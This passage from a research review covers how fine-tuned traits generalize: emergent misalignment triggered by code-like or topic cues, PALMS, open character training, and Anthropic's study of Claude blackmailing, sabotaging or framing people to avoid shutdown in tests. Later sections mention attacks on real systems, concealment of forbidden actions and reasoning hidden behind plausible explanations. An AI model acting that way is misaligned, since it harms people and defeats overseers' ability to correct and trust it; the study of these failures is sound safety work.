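| 20% | Plain | under 0.4% | under 2.1% |
| 20% | Python string | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Plain | under 0.4% | under 2.1% |
| 90% | Python string | 25.0% | 43.3% |

The instruction about Python strings is harmless and unrelated to questions about wishes or money. It matters only because it makes the prompt look like the training data. Evidently, the ordinary conversations taught the models to behave well in ordinary conversation but didn't stop them from misbehaving when a prompt looked like a coding task.

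A topic can also cue misaligned answers. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

A prompt's wording can affect a trained model's behavior more than its meaning does. One proposed way to keep bad behavior from spreading is to add a system prompt during training that presents the behavior as acceptable, so that the model doesn't learn it as its default. Models trained this way behaved well on plain prompts but misbehaved when a system prompt had a similar form to the training one, even if it meant the opposite. A model that had learned to behave badly when permitted would not misbehave under a prompt with the opposite meaning.

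These results also weaken the evidence that the misalignment is easy to undo. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on secure code after it had been trained on insecure code. After 35 updates with batches of four examples, it gave almost no misaligned answers. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well. But when Dubiński and colleagues followed training on insecure code with up to 10,000 examples of good conversation, cues related to code still brought out misaligned answers.

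A surface feature of the training data can make a model appear to recover quickly. Rao and colleagues alternated between training a model on risky and safe financial advice, using 6,000 questions that had both kinds of answer. The misaligned model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and then to resist becoming misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again.

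Leaking style explains well when some of these models misbehave, but it's a poor explanation of what they do. Insecure code doesn't contain praise for Nazis that a model could copy, and nothing about a Python string calls for such praise. The persona account can accommodate both facts if training ties a broad character to a narrow cue, and Dubiński and colleagues themselves use the term "conditional personas". Training on flawed data alone doesn't restrict the character to particular contexts, so it appears in many. Adding examples of good behavior in a different format does restrict it, and the format of the flawed data becomes the trigger.

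The same thing could happen to a trait that a developer wants. If the 100 replies that admit uncertainty about obscure history are mixed with thousands of ordinary chat responses, most of them confident, the model might learn to admit uncertainty only when a prompt looks like a short history question. It would do so in new words and about new facts, so its answers to history questions would not reveal the problem, but it would remain as confident as before everywhere else. To prevent this, the ordinary responses would also need to include admissions of uncertainty, in their own formats, so that the format of a prompt no longer predicts whether the model should express doubt.

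## Attempts to train good character from few examples

Developers would like good traits to generalize from a small set of examples to situations the examples don't cover, as bad traits do in emergent misalignment. Good traits can generalize this way, but how far depends heavily on what the examples contain. The effect of repeating the examples is much less clear.

### Eighty answers for GPT-3

An early attempt used only 80 examples. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) wrote down the positions they wanted GPT-3 to take on eight sensitive subjects. For instance, it should treat attractiveness as subjective and leave diagnosis to doctors. A professional writer then answered 80 questions in line with these positions. Seventy covered broad topics, such as housing policy, and the other ten focused on subjects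 on which the model had at first done badly.

The researchers trained for two epochs, following a rule of thumb from earlier experiments. With batches of four, the largest model received 40 updates, so this experiment tests training on few examples with hardly any repetition.

The researchers tested each model on 40 new questions, five per subject, and collected three answers to each. Raters who didn't know which model had written an answer scored it from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the intended position. The table gives the averages for the largest model (175 billion parameters).

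| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behavior | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Political opinion | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 |
| Abuse and violence | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |

An automatic scorer also estimated how likely a reader would be to find each answer toxic. Among the largest models, the original had the highest average toxicity score and the fine-tuned one had the lowest. A control model trained on 100 neutral passages from books and Wikipedia scored in between.

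For 34 of the 40 test questions, the training set contained no similar question, so recall can't explain the improvement. But the average rating rose by 1.80 points on human characteristics and only 0.21 on terrorism. Of the five targeted training examples that Solaiman and Dennison print, two are about being attractive or likable and none is about terrorism or sex. The gains may have been largest on questions close to the training data, though each average covers only 15 answers.

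Some of the fine-tuned model's answers look like templates. When asked who the most beautiful person is, it said that it depends on whom you ask, then listed what some people believe, what other people believe and what "still others" believe. A training answer about beauty has almost the same structure. But the model had not simply learned to call everything subjective, because when asked whether terrorist attacks can be justified, it said that there are no moral grounds for them. When a child described abuse by a teacher, the model identified the abuse and suggested telling the police, but it also told the child to be grateful for having a choice. The researchers picked the answers closest to the average rating, so these are typical.

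The control experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning the form of an answer rather than the positions. The control passages weren't answers to questions, and GPT-3 without assistant training often drifted into anecdotes or polemics instead of answering. In pilot runs, the team looked at punctuation, whether the model answered the question, and whether its answers were as long as the training answers. These measures mostly leveled off at around 60 examples, so that number was roughly enough to teach the largest model the form of an answer. The pilot runs didn't measure how many examples it needed to learn the positions. A control set of 80 equally calm answers on neutral subjects would help separate the effect of form from the effect of the positions.

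All 40 test questions also had the same question-and-answer format as the training data. The closest test to a change of format used unfinished sentences about social groups, and the researchers recorded the most common descriptive word in the completions. The results were mixed. For white people, the largest model's word changed from "supremacist" to "Canadians", while the smallest model's changed from "closeted" to "supremacist".

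### Personas that survive an instruction to drop them

"Character training" is AI companies' term for training that shapes an assistant's persona, including its tone and apparent values. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, built an open version and applied it to three assistant models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, including sarcastic, loving and misaligned ones.

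Training had two stages. In the first, a larger model answered a set of prompts while playing the persona, and the small model answered the same prompts in its ordinary voice. The small model was then trained to raise the probability of the larger model's answers relative to its own. In the second stage, the small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on these transcripts for one epoch, or 375 updates.

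To test whether the persona was more than an act, the researchers added instructions to 500 new prompts telling the model to drop any role-play and answer as its real self. They then used a classifier trained to tell the 11 personas apart to identify the persona from each answer. Models given a persona only through a system prompt often went back to answering as a generic helpful assistant. On average across the three models, trained personas were easier to recognize than those produced by a system prompt or by steering, which adds a fixed direction to the model's internal activity.

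In another test, the original model answered a question in its ordinary voice, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when the classifier makes no mistakes.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Like the last step of the ladder of tests, these tests set the trained behavior against a competing influence, and the behavior mostly held. But the classifier may be responding mainly to tone. Maiya and colleagues describe their training as changing manner more than content, and a model that makes sarcastic remarks in every situation would pass. The second stage also added a great deal of data, so its benefit may come from the amount of training rather than the self-reflection. The paper leaves experiments with the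 amount and diversity of this data to future work.

Another experiment comes closer to measuring values. The researchers told each model to adopt one of two traits, drawn from a list of about 150, without saying which. A judge inferred the choice from the model's answer, and the researchers ranked the traits using 25,000 such choices. After training with the loving persona, the average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87. The models also chose opposing traits such as arrogance less often, even though the first-person statements describe only desired behavior. Some traits had to be chosen less often if others were chosen more, but it is informative that the opposing traits were among those that declined.

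The paper's results on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, allow a comparison between wanted and unwanted traits. The researchers scored the test from the probabilities the models gave to candidate answers, a format quite unlike the training conversations. The "flourishing" persona is a candid assistant that tells hard truths for the good of humanity, while the misaligned persona gives plausible but misleading advice.

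| Model | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.9% | 42.9% | 45.4% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.7% | 47.9% | 47.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9% | 44.5% | 46.6% | 35.8% |

The misaligned persona lowered the score by 8 to 19 points, while the candid one didn't clearly raise it in any model and lowered it by 7 points in Qwen. A candid manner evidently doesn't make a model more accurate. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the candid persona, though, because a model can easily choose more wrong answers, while its knowledge limits how many right ones it can choose, and all three models had already had assistant training.

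### Advice about dilemmas and rehearsal of the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, compared a narrow and a broad way of teaching the same behavior. In three kinds of fictional test, Claude Sonnet 4 had a goal and an unethical way to reach it: blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaging research, or framing someone for a crime. Averaged over the three, it acted unethically 22% of the time.

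The team first trained the model on cases much like the tests. Claude wrote the scenarios, and the team kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Training on these reduced the rate only to 15%. The team then generated new responses with an extra instruction, such as to be open about uncertainty and respect human decisions, and removed the instruction before training. The new responses contained more reasoning about ethics, and training on them worked much better.

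The other dataset contained no test-like cases. In it, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma they face, and the assistant replies thoughtfully but takes no action. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to let automated defenses act without human approval. That conversation is about 1,000 tokens long, so the 3-million-token dataset may contain around 3,000 conversations.

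| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned behavior in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like cases, temptation resisted | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like cases, more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The models in the last two rows were indistinguishable on the tests but differed on a separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of misbehavior. Training on test-like cases didn't reduce misalignment on the audit. The model trained on advice had the best overall score of the models compared, including those trained on 10 to 28 times as much test-like data.

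This contrast directly tests whether a model learned a disposition or a template. A model that learned a template from the test-like cases should behave well on prompts resembling those cases and otherwise behave much as before, and the model trained on them did. A template learned from the advice conversations should lead to good advice in chat but little gain on the tests, where nobody asks for advice and the model acts for itself using software tools. But the model trained on those conversations improved on both the tests and the audit, as a model with a disposition would.

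However, the advice was somewhat related to the tests. The team started from a description of the problem, a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its interests, when creating the advice. Many of the users could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or evading oversight, so the advice differed from the tests much more in format and in the model's role than in subject. The audit is therefore the better evidence that the training generalized broadly.

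Kutasov and colleagues see the same pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on cases resembling the tests and almost never blackmailed anyone in those tests. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on test-like cases. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled runs with Sonnet 4 are more informative.

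### Reasons or better answers

The team interprets these results to mean that reasons matter more than actions. The assistant resists the temptation in both versions of the test-like data, but training on the version with more ethical reasoning cut the misalignment rate to 3%, compared with 15% for the other version. Repeating some of these comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set gave similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

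The advice data gave a similar result. In the last step of producing it, Claude rewrote each response while looking at the relevant part of *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the values and behavior it intends for Claude. Without that rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%, close to the original 22%. Unfamiliar situations alone therefore did little, and most of the reduction in misalignment came from the content of the responses.

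Neither comparison fully isolates the effect of giving reasons. One sample response written without the extra instruction still refuses to sabotage a rival system on the grounds that this would compromise the assistant's integrity, so the two versions differ in how much reasoning they contain. The rewriting could also have changed the tone, the advice or how much the response deferred to human judgement. A cleaner experiment would keep each recommendation and delete only the explanation.

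Weighing up options could be a template with a very broad trigger. After training on advice, the model responded to the blackmail scenario by working through five numbered options and rejecting blackmail as a betrayal of basic principles. That is the right response to a dilemma, but a model that had learned a template might also look for an ethical problem when asked to rename some files, where a model with a disposition would just rename them.

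### Documents and stories about the character

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave, much of it from science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Its good behavior therefore depended partly on a cue, the name Claude, much as some misbehavior appears only when a prompt resembles insecure code.

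To change these expectations, the team trained base models on invented documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well, then gave them a small amount of ordinary chat training. The best mixture cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. This approach needs far more data than the advice did. One document set had over 300 million tokens, and blackmail was still declining as the set grew to 350 million.

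The team reports that models that recalled the constitution better also did better on open-ended questions about values and on the blackmail test. This is evidence against the possibility that models memorize the constitution without acting on it, but these models had trained on different amounts of data, and more data could improve recall and behavior separately. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. That gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that knowing about a character is still at least partly separate from having it.

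The team also tested whether the effects survived further training by giving several versions of a smaller Claude model the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded harmless behavior. The versions trained on constitutional documents kept their advantage. This is a fairly gentle test, because both stages of training pushed in the same direction. Fine-tuning the same models on insecure code would be a harder test.

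### Which factors the experiments varied

The three studies changed different things, and none of them isolated repetition.

| Study | Repetition | Number of examples | Variety of format | Presence of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solaiman and Dennison | Always 2 epochs | Varied in pilot runs, judged by form | Not varied | Not varied |
| Maiya and colleagues | 1 epoch in the second stage | Not varied separately | Not varied separately | Not varied |
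| Kutasov and colleagues | Epochs not stated | Varied | Varied | Varied, along with other qualities |

The 2021 study mainly compared answers that expressed the chosen values with neutral text. *Open Character Training* compared training with and without the self-written transcripts. *Teaching Claude Why* covers the most factors. In a reinforcement-learning experiment on format, the team kept users' requests the same but varied the system prompts and added descriptions of tools that the model never needed. Results on the blackmail and sabotage tests improved slightly faster, which fits the theoretical prediction that varying the format leads a model to learn more about the trait and less about the format. In another experiment, the team rewrote documents about the constitution as chat conversations. Models trained on the documents recalled the content better, but the format made less difference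 on open-ended questions about values.

LIMA includes 13 refusal examples, but its published safety results cover only one checkpoint, so they can't show how behavior changed over training. A reasonable start would be four training runs on advice conversations, all with the same number of updates. Two would use 3,000 conversations once and two would use 300 conversations ten times, with one run in each pair including the explanations and the other omitting them. If repetition mainly strengthens a template, the models trained on 300 conversations should give equally good advice in chat but do worse on the audit than those trained on 3,000. If the explanations protect against this, the drop in audit performance should be smaller for the models trained with them.

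### Disagreement about how far the training reaches

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's interpretability team was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement, not the result of a controlled experiment, but the team helps investigate Claude's failures, including attacks on real people's computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

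The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found poor generalization when they trained on cases similar to their tests, and they showed success with advice only on older models and a limited set of tests. They say they can't rule out harmful behavior in situations their tests don't cover. Anthropic similarly warns in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behavior may not always match the document's ideals.

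Evidence about specific faults is more encouraging. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods to reduce one fault at a time, such as deception or flattery. Each training run took about 30 minutes on a single processor. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Short training can therefore have effects beyond the tests it was designed for, although reducing a known fault is a narrower goal than forming a character.

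Lindsey raises another problem for training that relies on reasons. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The advice data trains the explanations a user sees, and a model could learn to write good explanations for decisions it reaches in some other way. A developer would then have to judge the trait by what the model does in unfamiliar situations, since its explanations could be just as good whether or not it had the trait.
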